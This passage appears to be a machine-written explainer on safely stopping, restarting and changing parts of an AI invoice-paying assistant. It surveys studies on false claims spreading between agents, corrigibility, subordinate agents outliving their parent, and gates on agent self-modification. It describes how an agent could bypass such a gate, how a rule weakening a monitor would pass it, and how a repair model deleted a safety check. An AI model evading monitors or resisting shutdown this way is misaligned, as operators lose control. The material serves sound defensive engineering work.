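They describe the spread with a model similar to those for infectious diseases. If *s* is the probability that an agent holds the false claim, then one round later it is:

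s(next) = (1 − δ) × s + (1 − s) × f

Here δ is the probability that an agent drops the claim, and *f* is the probability that an agent without it picks it up from the others. In each round, every agent that holds the claim has one chance, with probability β, of passing it to an agent that reads its messages. At β = 0.37, an agent that reads messages from two other agents that both hold the claim has a probability of 1 − 0.63², or about 60%, of adopting it in one round.

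The table shows the values that best fitted the results for four ways of organising the agents.

| Organisation | β | δ | Agents holding the claim at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central agent connected to the rest | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Layers, each passing work to the next | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92.0% |
| Layers that also communicate sideways | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82.3% |
| Agents that communicate without a centre | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98.2% |

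The most worrying result is the very low values of δ, which mean that agents almost never dropped the claim once they had adopted it. As a result, nearly every agent ended up holding the claim, even in the group with the lowest β. The group without a centre took longer to reach that point, which would at least give an operator more time to intervene.

Xie and colleagues derive a warning sign for the early stage of the spread, when few agents hold the claim. It should grow if:

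β × ρ > δ

The spectral radius ρ measures how strongly the connections between agents feed back into each other. If five agents all read each other's messages, ρ is 4. With the table's values for agents without a centre, the left side is 0.37 × 4 = 1.48 and the right side is 0.025, so the claim should spread quickly.

The test is less useful for agents in a strict one-way chain. No message returns to an earlier agent, so ρ is 0 and the test gives no warning, even though a false claim can still pass from the first agent to the last. The fitted values also come from specific experiments, so they don't establish how well the model would predict a new group with different tasks.

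Xie and colleagues also built a program that traces claims through the agents' messages and intervenes when a false one starts to spread. It prevented the planted error from taking hold in at least 89% of runs, without changing which agents could communicate. This suggests that an operator can limit the spread of an error without removing an agent, though the program doesn't make the messages more reliable in general.

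Not every exchange between agents makes errors worse. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of agents on questions from ten fields, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B. Each agent received the question and all the previous answers, then wrote an improved one. They split the answers into separate factual claims and gave higher scores to claims with less support from reference facts and a model acting as judge.

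In chains of three agents, the average score fell by about 36%, from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. However, factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, possibly because later agents removed some correct claims along with doubtful ones. The score is an average over the claims that remain, so an agent can improve it by leaving a claim out instead of correcting it.

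The two studies are compatible because they concern different kinds of error. Xie and colleagues tracked one false claim they had planted, while Jamshidi and colleagues' main results cover errors the models made themselves. A group of agents could remove many ordinary mistakes and still accept a convincing false claim. For the invoice assistant, a second agent that reviews each payment might catch wrong sums but accept a forged change of bank details that the first agent had already approved.

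Measuring how agents respond to errors in the messages they receive can help predict which groups of agents are vulnerable. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured separately how each agent assembled its input from other agents' messages and how it processed that input. They combined these measurements to predict how strongly errors would affect the final answer, and tested the predictions on three Qwen models, six ways of organising the agents, and ten sets of knowledge and reasoning tasks. The predicted ranking of effects had an average correlation of 0.84 with the actual ranking (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.47 for a method that predicted the final result directly.

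These results can't be used to determine *R* for an agent that disables its own parts, because the agents in these studies kept running and exchanged text that was sometimes false, whereas an assistant whose gateway has stopped exchanges nothing.

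## How to stop, restart and change parts safely

An operator who notices an assistant misbehaving often can't tell whether the cause is a stopped part, a bad setting or a false note in memory. The operator still has to choose whether to stop the whole assistant, stop some of it, restart a part or change a part, and any of these can make things worse.

### When a partial shutdown is worse than a complete one

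A complete shutdown seems more drastic than a partial one, but a partial shutdown can do more harm. The argument has four premises:

1. An agent does harm mainly through the parts that act, such as the assistant's model and the gateway that carries its payment orders.
2. The parts that check and repair, such as the monitor, the alert channel and the supervisor, limit this harm.
3. The acting parts can keep running after the checking parts have stopped.
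4. A complete shutdown stops the acting parts too.

If only the monitoring parts of an invoice-paying assistant stop, the assistant keeps making mistakes, and each one costs more because nobody hears about it in time. After a complete shutdown, it makes no new mistakes. The easiest fix is to let the assistant pay invoices only while its monitoring is working.

Stopping the system completely also does harm when people depend on it. Suppose the firm makes 100 payments a day and one in 2,000 goes to the wrong account. The firm recovers the money if it learns of the mistake the same day, and otherwise loses €10,000. Running without a monitor then costs an average of 100 × 1/2,000 × €10,000 = €500 a day. The firm should stop the assistant if this would lead to €200 a day in late fees, but keep it running while someone repairs the monitor if the fees would be €1,000 a day.

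In medicine, stopping may not be an option. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a design by Phan and colleagues (2020) for systems such as an artificial pancreas. When the learned controller issues a command that might be unsafe, the system switches to a simpler baseline controller. While the baseline controller runs, the system retrains the learned one, and later returns control to it.

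The reply is a sound objection to always stopping everything. But it doesn't justify leaving an unmonitored agent in charge of payments, because the operator can instead stop only the acting parts and keep the checking parts running.

### Safe mode

Spacecraft engineers have used this kind of partial shutdown for decades. A radio signal may take hours to reach a distant spacecraft, so the craft must first respond to a fault on its own. If its software detects a serious fault, it enters safe mode, in which it stops its scientific work, keeps its power and temperature within safe limits, points an antenna towards Earth and waits for commands.

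NASA's New Horizons probe switched to its backup computer and entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it flew past Pluto, because its main computer was overloaded. NASA lost contact for more than an hour. Engineers traced the fault to the timing of two tasks, and scientific work resumed three days later.

The engineers had chosen a different response for the flyby. If a fault occurred, the craft would try to correct it and continue its observations, because it couldn't turn round for a second attempt. The right safe state therefore depends on what the system is doing at the time.

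In safe mode, the invoice assistant could read mail and report problems but not make payments. The operator can enforce this by withdrawing the assistant's payment permission at the bank. That works whatever state the eight parts are in, and the assistant can't reverse it by editing its own files. Stopping the gateway instead would block alerts as well as payment orders, so the assistant couldn't report problems.

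### The order in which parts should stop

A full shutdown passes through a series of partial ones, so the order matters. For a planned stop, the operator could proceed as follows:

1. Stop accepting new invoices.
2. Finish the payments in progress, and record which ones went through.
3. Withdraw the payment permission.
4. Stop any subordinate agents, and confirm that each has stopped.
5. Send a final report through the alert channel.
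6. Tell the supervisor that the stop is deliberate, or it will restart the gateway within seconds.
7. Stop the model, the memory store and file search, then the monitor and the alert channel, and finally the gateway.

In an emergency, the operator should withdraw the payment permission first and accept that some batches will be half finished. When restarting the assistant, the operator should start the gateway, the alert channel and the monitor first, and restore the payment permission last, after a harmless fake problem has produced an alert.

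### Subordinate agents that outlive their parent

The fourth step is easy to miss. On most operating systems, a process can keep running after the process that started it has stopped. An agent may also have started processes on other machines, and some software is designed to restart them. *Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that runs agents written by language models. The program keeps a list of these agents on disk and restarts them all after a reboot. This is useful after a power cut, but it means that rebooting the computer doesn't remove an unwanted agent.

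Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues studied a theoretical version of the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with people's attempts to correct it or shut it down. It should not resist or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and preserve people's ability to shut it down even as it modifies itself or builds other agents.

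Soares and colleagues examine one proposal that adjusts an agent's goal so that it expects the same utility whether or not someone presses its shutdown button. The agent then gains nothing by preventing anyone from pressing the button. But it also gains nothing by making sure that its subordinate agents will shut down, so it might build ones that don't if they take slightly fewer resources. The researchers found no design that met all their requirements.

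Even without solving this problem, an operator can limit the damage by giving each subordinate agent a permission that expires. For example, the bank might accept a subordinate agent's payments for only ten minutes at a time, with only the main assistant able to renew the permission. If the subordinate agent makes 30 payments an hour, it can make at most five after the main assistant stops. The bank has to enforce the limit, because a faulty agent might ignore its own timer. But a brief failure of the main assistant also interrupts subordinate agents that were working properly.

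### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for stopping "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a "halt in a safe state".

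Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to do this but doesn't make them compulsory. For systems that keep learning in use, it also requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later operation.

The Act doesn't define a safe state for each system, so the provider has to. If a provider's stop button left subordinate agents running, the provider would find it hard to argue that the system had halted safely.

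An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. An assistant that only pays a firm's invoices probably isn't high-risk, but one that also ranks job applicants probably is.

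### Restarting one part at a time

A program normally has an orderly way to stop and a separate procedure for recovering from a crash. The recovery procedure rarely runs, so its faults can stay hidden until a crash. *Crash-Only Software* (Candea and Fox, 2003) proposed removing the orderly stop. A crash-only program stops only by crashing and starts only by recovering, so every ordinary start also tests the recovery procedure.

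Stopping a part by crashing it works only if the crash doesn't destroy anything important. The program therefore has to store any information it will need later outside the process that may crash. Other parts must also be able to repeat a request that got no answer, but repeating a payment request could make the payment twice. Programs commonly prevent this by giving each payment a unique number, so that the bank can recognise and reject a repeat.

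Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues (2004), in *Microreboot*, applied the idea to an internet auction site. They stored its data separately from its running components, so they could restart one faulty component while the rest of the site kept working. These "microreboots" fixed most of the failures that a full restart would have fixed, and they were at least ten times as fast. A component typically restarted in about half a second, compared with about 19 seconds for the whole server process. Users also lost far less work.

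When restarts are this fast, an operator can act on weaker evidence. Restarting single components 38 times takes as long as restarting the server once, so even if 37 of those restarts were unnecessary, the total interruption would be no longer than a server restart. But the auction site had well-separated components. Even a fast restart of the assistant's gateway would interrupt the five parts that need it.

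Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone exchanges, made a similar approach common. An Erlang supervisor can restart the failed process alone, the failed process and those that started after it, or all the processes it supervises. Restarting only the failed process suits the assistant's memory store. Restarting the later processes too might suit the gateway, because other parts could still have broken connections to it.

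An Erlang supervisor also has a restart limit, which is one restart in five seconds by default. If a process fails more often than the limit allows, the supervisor stops all the processes it manages and then itself, and a higher supervisor then handles the failure.

Wactorz follows the Erlang tradition, except that it never stops trying to restart a crashed agent. It restarts only that agent and reloads its saved state. After repeated crashes, it waits longer before each new attempt, first for minutes and eventually for up to an hour. Kasnesis and colleagues reason that most outages end, and that an agent the system stopped restarting would stay down until somebody noticed.

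Restarting an agent about once an hour works well if it needs a weather service that is down for six hours, since the agent recovers within about an hour of the service. It works less well for a permanent fault, because the system would keep trying about 24 times a day, and an agent that sends a message before it crashes would send 24 messages. Alerting a person after the first few failures would reduce this risk while still allowing the agent to recover automatically.

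### When a restart cannot help

Restarting a process can't help if it then loads the same malformed file, false note or damaged model weights, or resumes the task that caused the restart, as in the OpenClaw restart loop.

If an agent's code can't run, Wactorz reports the fault to the user instead of restarting the agent. If the code runs but keeps producing errors, Wactorz sends the code and the error message to a language model, which rewrites the code.

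In a demonstration, a user asked for an agent that would count the people a camera detected and divide by zero once the count reached ten. The agent produced three errors in four seconds. The model then rewrote the agent's code, and the count continued to 11 and 12 without starting again from zero. But the new code left out the division the user had asked for. Kasnesis and colleagues acknowledge that such a repair gets an agent running again but does not restore what the user intended.

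The demonstration covered one run of one planned fault and didn't measure how often repairs succeed. It still shows a danger for the invoice assistant. If the assistant's bank-detail check crashed on an unusual account number, a model could stop the errors by deleting the check, and the supervisor would then report a healthy process.

### Two periods of danger

Replacing faulty code or settings may fix problems that a restart can't, but it brings new risks. Luo and colleagues, who reviewed research on self-improving robots, write that a change can do harm during trials before it is adopted, or afterwards, when the changed system may get into situations that its old safeguards weren't designed for.

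The two can combine. In their example, a robot crushes an object while testing a new movement. A revised reset routine then leaves the object out of reach, and a faulty detector records the attempt as useful experience. Restoring the old software wouldn't repair the object, so the robot also needs limits on what it may do during a trial.

Trying a change on a copy of a software agent removes much of the first danger. The copy should have its own files and no access to real money or customers. A more realistic test is to run the new version beside the old one on the same real inputs but ignore the new version's decisions. Wactorz can do this with its agents' trained models, and a person can require a new model to do better than the old one over a minimum number of days before it takes over. This kind of test wouldn't show how suppliers react to the new version's messages, because it never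 sends any.

An operator can reduce the second danger by keeping the old version ready until the new one is shown to work. When Wactorz moves an agent to another computer, the original computer keeps its copy until the new computer confirms that the agent has started. If no confirmation arrives, the system instructs the new computer to drop the agent and restarts it on the original computer. The system therefore automatically reverses a change that leaves the agent unable to communicate.

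After a rollback, the assistant's parts also have to work together. Luo and colleagues recommend saving compatible versions of several parts as a bundle. If the assistant has changed the format of its notes since Monday, restoring only Monday's memory program could leave it unable to read them. Restoring the notes along with the program also reduces the ratchet problem, in which leftover memories preserve the effect of a removed instruction.

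### What OpenClaw saves and restores

OpenClaw has several of these safeguards, though a person has to operate some of them. For example, it saves its "last known good" settings but restores them only when someone runs `openclaw doctor --fix`.

According to OpenClaw's *Config validation and checks*, the repair command keeps up to 32 of the most recent broken files for inspection. If it can't save the broken file, it postpones the repair and leaves the active settings unchanged. When a person starts the gateway at a keyboard, OpenClaw can offer to run the repair and retry once. When a process supervisor starts the gateway, OpenClaw only prints the command, and the message may go unread for days.

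Automatic restoration would shorten such outages, but it could also undo deliberate security changes. If an operator removes a former employee from the list of people who may message the assistant, but makes a typing error elsewhere in the file, restoring the earlier settings would let the former employee back in without alerting the operator. A compromise would be to restore the old settings, keep payments blocked and alert the operator.

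"Known good" also shows only that the gateway started with the saved settings, not that every safeguard was on. If an agent turned off the automatic restarts of stale channels and the gateway then started normally, the saved copy would contain the harmful setting.

OpenClaw's limits on restarts are modest. It has since raised its limit on control commands from three a minute to 30 a minute for each type of command. It waits 30 seconds between restarts, so a loop could still restart the gateway up to 2,880 times a day. The wait gives a person time to step in, but only a limit on total restarts would end the loop.

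### An outside gate for an agent's own rules

The most detailed test of controlled change so far comes from *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*. The agent in this system can propose lasting rules for its own behaviour, but a program that the agent can't edit decides which ones to keep. The system works in four stages:

1. **Detect.** A scoring service rates the agent's progress from 0 to 1 as it works. The system reacts if the best score is still below 0.5 and ten scored steps have passed without a gain of at least 0.02. It also reacts if the score falls more than 0.15 below its best. A low score alone doesn't trigger it, because a long task often starts with one.
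2. **Notice.** The system records the problem in a workspace outside the conversation. It saves the session as evidence only if a second check confirms a specific failure, such as a call to the wrong tool.
3. **Heal.** The agent reads the notice, examines what happened and writes a candidate rule, such as to check a file's location before deleting it.
4. **Validate.** The system tests the rule and either keeps or rejects it.

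In the main test, the system applies the new rule and replays up to three saved sessions that contain the failure and up to two protected sessions, in which the agent did well on at least some measures. The rule passes only if the relevant score rises by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions and no score falls by 0.05 or more in any session.

When a session can't be replayed, the system applies the rule in the next three real sessions and keeps it if the failure disappears or becomes at least five percentage points less frequent. This test is much weaker, partly because it includes no protected sessions and so can't detect side effects. Also, if there is no earlier record, the system assumes that the failure used to occur every time, so a rule passes even if the failure recurs in two of the three sessions.

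The researchers compared agents with and without the system on four sets of tasks: using phone-style apps, working at a command line, serving airline customers, and serving shop customers. They ran each set with four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, for a total of 16 comparisons. Each agent attempted each task four times.

The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the system rejected 1,062 of them. Replay decided 803 cases:

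| Result of the replay | Rules |
|---|---|
| Fixed the failure without harming a protected result | 420 kept |
| Fixed the failure but harmed a protected result | 211 rejected |
| Didn't fix the failure | 172 rejected |

Of the 631 rules that fixed the failure they were written for, about a third also made something else worse. A system that tested only the original failure would have kept all 631. This count is the study's most useful result, because earlier work on self-modifying agents mostly described such damage in theory.

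The number could be too low or too high. Two protected sessions can't reveal every side effect, so some of the 420 accepted rules probably also did harm. But models vary from run to run, and the researchers didn't repeat the replays to check whether the verdicts held. With five sessions and five scores, the system makes up to 25 comparisons. If each of the 25 had an independent 3% chance of showing a false drop, a harmless rule would fail about 53% of the time (1 − 0.97<sup>25</sup>).

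The weaker test rejected nothing on the command-line tasks, where replay was impossible. This is more likely because the test was too easy to pass than because the agents wrote unusually good rules.

The evidence that the system improves performance is weaker. Average scores were higher with it in all 16 comparisons, which is unlikely to be luck, but most of the gains were small. Only two were statistically clear: from 0.701 to 0.723 for GPT-5.6 Terra on the app tasks, and from 0.669 to 0.701 for Claude Sonnet 5 in the shop. These gains also don't show that the gate itself helped, because the researchers didn't compare it with agents that adopt the same kind of rules immediately.

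Rules that pass testing separately may also do harm together. On the app tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna's advantage over the unmodified agent fell from 0.017 in the first quarter of the run to −0.016 in the last, while its active rules grew from 13 to 70. A second safeguard retests the accumulated rules on all the saved cases, but it checks for drops of at least 0.05 in a single case, so it could miss a small decline spread over many tasks. The decline may also be due to chance. The researchers looked for trends in five runs, and the probability that at least one would show a trend this strong by chance is about 11%.

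The protection raised total model costs from $177 to $304. Tasks also took between 1.7 and seven times as long, mainly because the agent had to wait for its scores. A firm might accept the added cost and delay for changes to payment rules but not for changes to the wording of its emails.

The design assumes the agent can't reach the scoring service, the gate, the saved sessions or the record of decisions. It also assumes the agent isn't trying to bypass the gate, for example by storing a rule somewhere else. The scores measure how well the agent does its tasks, so a rule that weakened the monitor without affecting those tasks would pass the gate.

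### Whether a gate is worth having

Research on robots suggests that checking changes before accepting them helps, but that a very strict check can stop progress. Luo and colleagues describe a study by Wei and colleagues (2026) in which one agent repeatedly revised the harness of another that controlled a simulated robot. Accepting every revision made the robot perform worse within a few rounds. Accepting a revision only if it beat the current version raised the success rate on separate test tasks from 51% to 67%.

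Ma and Wu (2026), also in the review, found a case where gates did harm. In a simulated pushing task, a gate that required very strong evidence accepted no updates, and a more sensitive one accepted 31.6% of them. In separate runs, the robot learned better when it adopted every update than with either gate.

These results are compatible because bad updates do more harm in some settings than in others. Adopting every update makes sense if most are good and a bad one only causes a failed push in a simulation, but much less sense if one bad update can make an agent send money to a criminal. An operator could therefore let the assistant change its file search after a quick test, but require a long test and a person's approval for changes to payments.

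### Replacing a part without a full restart

Restarting a program to install even a small change interrupts its work and discards whatever it hadn't saved. *A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability* proposes a way to add and remove parts while the rest of a program runs, using two main mechanisms.

The first keeps an inverse, an action that undoes an earlier one, for every change a part makes to its shared surroundings. Suppose file search adds a search command, opens an index and schedules a nightly update. When the agent removes file search, the program cancels the update, closes the index and deletes the command. Otherwise, the update might keep running and fail because its index was gone.

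In the second mechanism, each part declares what it needs. Whenever something changes, the program starts the parts whose requirements are now met and stops those whose requirements aren't. If the payment tool declares that it needs the monitor, and the monitor declares that it needs the alert channel, losing the alert channel still stops payments, but in an orderly way that leaves the system in a state the designers chose.

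The paper proves that these mechanisms work under its formal assumptions, and the researchers built them into a software framework called Cordis. The proofs don't apply if a developer forgets to declare a dependency, which is a realistic risk. Only seven of the 100 most popular Visual Studio Code extensions declare a dependency on another extension that isn't built in, though the researchers attribute this mostly to a design that gives extensions little reason to rely on each other. Some actions, such as sending an email, also can't be undone.

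### The safeguards in the eight-part assistant

Suppose the operator applies these ideas to the invoice assistant. The supervisor runs under a separate user account, so the model can't stop or edit it. The assistant can propose changes, but a separate program tests them on a copy and adopts the ones that pass. The operator also keeps a bundle of working settings, notes and programs where the assistant can't write to it.

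If the assistant proposes switching off file search to save memory, the program makes the change on the copy, then stops the copy's memory store. The copy can no longer look anything up, so the program rejects the change. The change would have passed a test that used only ordinary invoices.

The next table shows what each safeguard does and what it leaves unsolved.

| Safeguard | What it helps with | What can still go wrong |
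|---|---|---|
| Supervisor under a separate account | The model stops or edits the supervisor | The supervisor has a fault of its own |
| Trial on a copy | A malformed setting stops the gateway | The fault appears only in real work |
| Saved bundle of compatible versions | A change turns out badly after adoption | The assistant has already paid someone |
| At most three restarts an hour, then an alert | A fault causes endless restarts | The assistant stays down until a person acts |
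| Hourly message to a separate computer | The monitor or alert channel stops | The monitor runs but misses errors |
| Payment permission held at the bank | The assistant pays while nobody is checking | The operator withdraws the permission too late |

The risk that the supervisor itself will fail is difficult to remove entirely. If it stops silently, this has no effect until the gateway next crashes, which in the earlier example takes 99 hours on average. A second supervisor could restart the first, but it could fail too, and so could a third. It helps more to make the last checker very simple and run it on different hardware. For example, a separate computer could send a text message when the hourly signal fails to arrive. This setup has few ways to fail, and it works without identifying which part failed.

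A supervisor that restarts parts too readily can also cause an outage. Suppose it restarts the gateway whenever a reply takes longer than 10 seconds, and month-end work slows replies to 12 seconds. It will then keep stopping a healthy gateway mid-task. The limit of three restarts an hour stops this, but once the limit is reached, a real crash would leave the gateway down until a person responded. The operator can find this kind of fault in advance by testing the supervisor under heavy load as well as by stopping the gateway.

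The other hard problem is that a test can fail to show that a rarely used part, such as the bank-detail check, is needed. The operator can save a staged fraud as a protected case, but this helps only if the test uses it. A system that picks two of 50 cases at random would include the fraud case 4% of the time, so the operator should require that case in every test.

That works for rare events that someone has already thought of. For the rest, the operator can keep a part after the assistant switches it off. If the old program, its settings and a compatible bundle stay on disk for a year or more, someone who discovers late that the part is needed can at least restore it quickly.
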